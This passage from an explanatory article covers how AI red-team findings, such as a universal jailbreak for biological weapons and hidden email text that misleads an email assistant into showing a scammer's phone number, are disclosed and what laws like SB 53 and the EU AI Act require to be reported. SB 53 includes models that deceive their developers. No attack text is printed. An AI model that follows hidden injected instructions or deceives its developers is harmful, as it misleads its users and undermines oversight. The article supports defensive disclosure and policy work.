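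Researchers can usually safely publish a flaw in ordinary software once the maker has fixed it. A weakness in a model may never become safe to publish, because training may reduce an attack's success rate without stopping it, and the same attack may work on models from companies the researcher never contacted. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and they recommend strict control over who sees such findings.

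How much detail to publish depends largely on who could act on it. Cursor's users could use the details to block the program or isolate unfamiliar projects, and its maker had already had seven months to act. Developers of other models can act on the text of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but members of the public can't, which is a reason to send the text to those developers privately and publish only that the jailbreak exists and how well the defences held.

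The email assistant falls between these cases. People in the field already know that hidden text can mislead an assistant, so keeping the method secret protects nobody. The exact wording of an email that works 28% of the time is more useful to a scammer than to a user. A company can withhold that email and still warn its users never to call a phone number from a summary.

### Proposals for a common system

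In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues from software security, machine learning, law and policy proposed three reforms in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour. New infrastructure would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, since some jailbreaks work on several developers' models.

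Adoption of standard practices for reporting AI flaws has been partial. AVID's entries show that model flaws can be recorded in a standard format, but Cursor's customers were still asking for a basic advisory in 2026. Bounties now cover more AI flaws than they did in 2023, though many still exclude jailbreaks.

Companies that share findings with each other are mainly the largest ones. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. A small firm that builds an email assistant on one of these companies' models is outside the agreement and would have to rely on its supplier to pass on a warning.

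### What the law requires

The new AI laws mostly require companies to report harm, and a red team's job is to find a weakness before it causes any.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers only theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk. The last case excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and say how far outsiders took part. Some red-team results will reach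 the public through these summaries, but the law doesn't require developers to report problems as minor as a misleading email summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers similar developers and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering red teaming itself. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing, document it, and give regulators the records on request. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, but they don't have to publish each finding. The testing and reporting duties would not usually apply to a company that only builds an email assistant on such a model.

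Two broader European laws would apply sooner to an attack on the assistant. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to give notice of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without permission, so a red team's success doesn't count. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the authorities after learning of a breach of personal data. A red team that uses invented accounts exposes nobody's data, but this deadline would apply if a scammer sent the same email to a real customer and private messages leaked.
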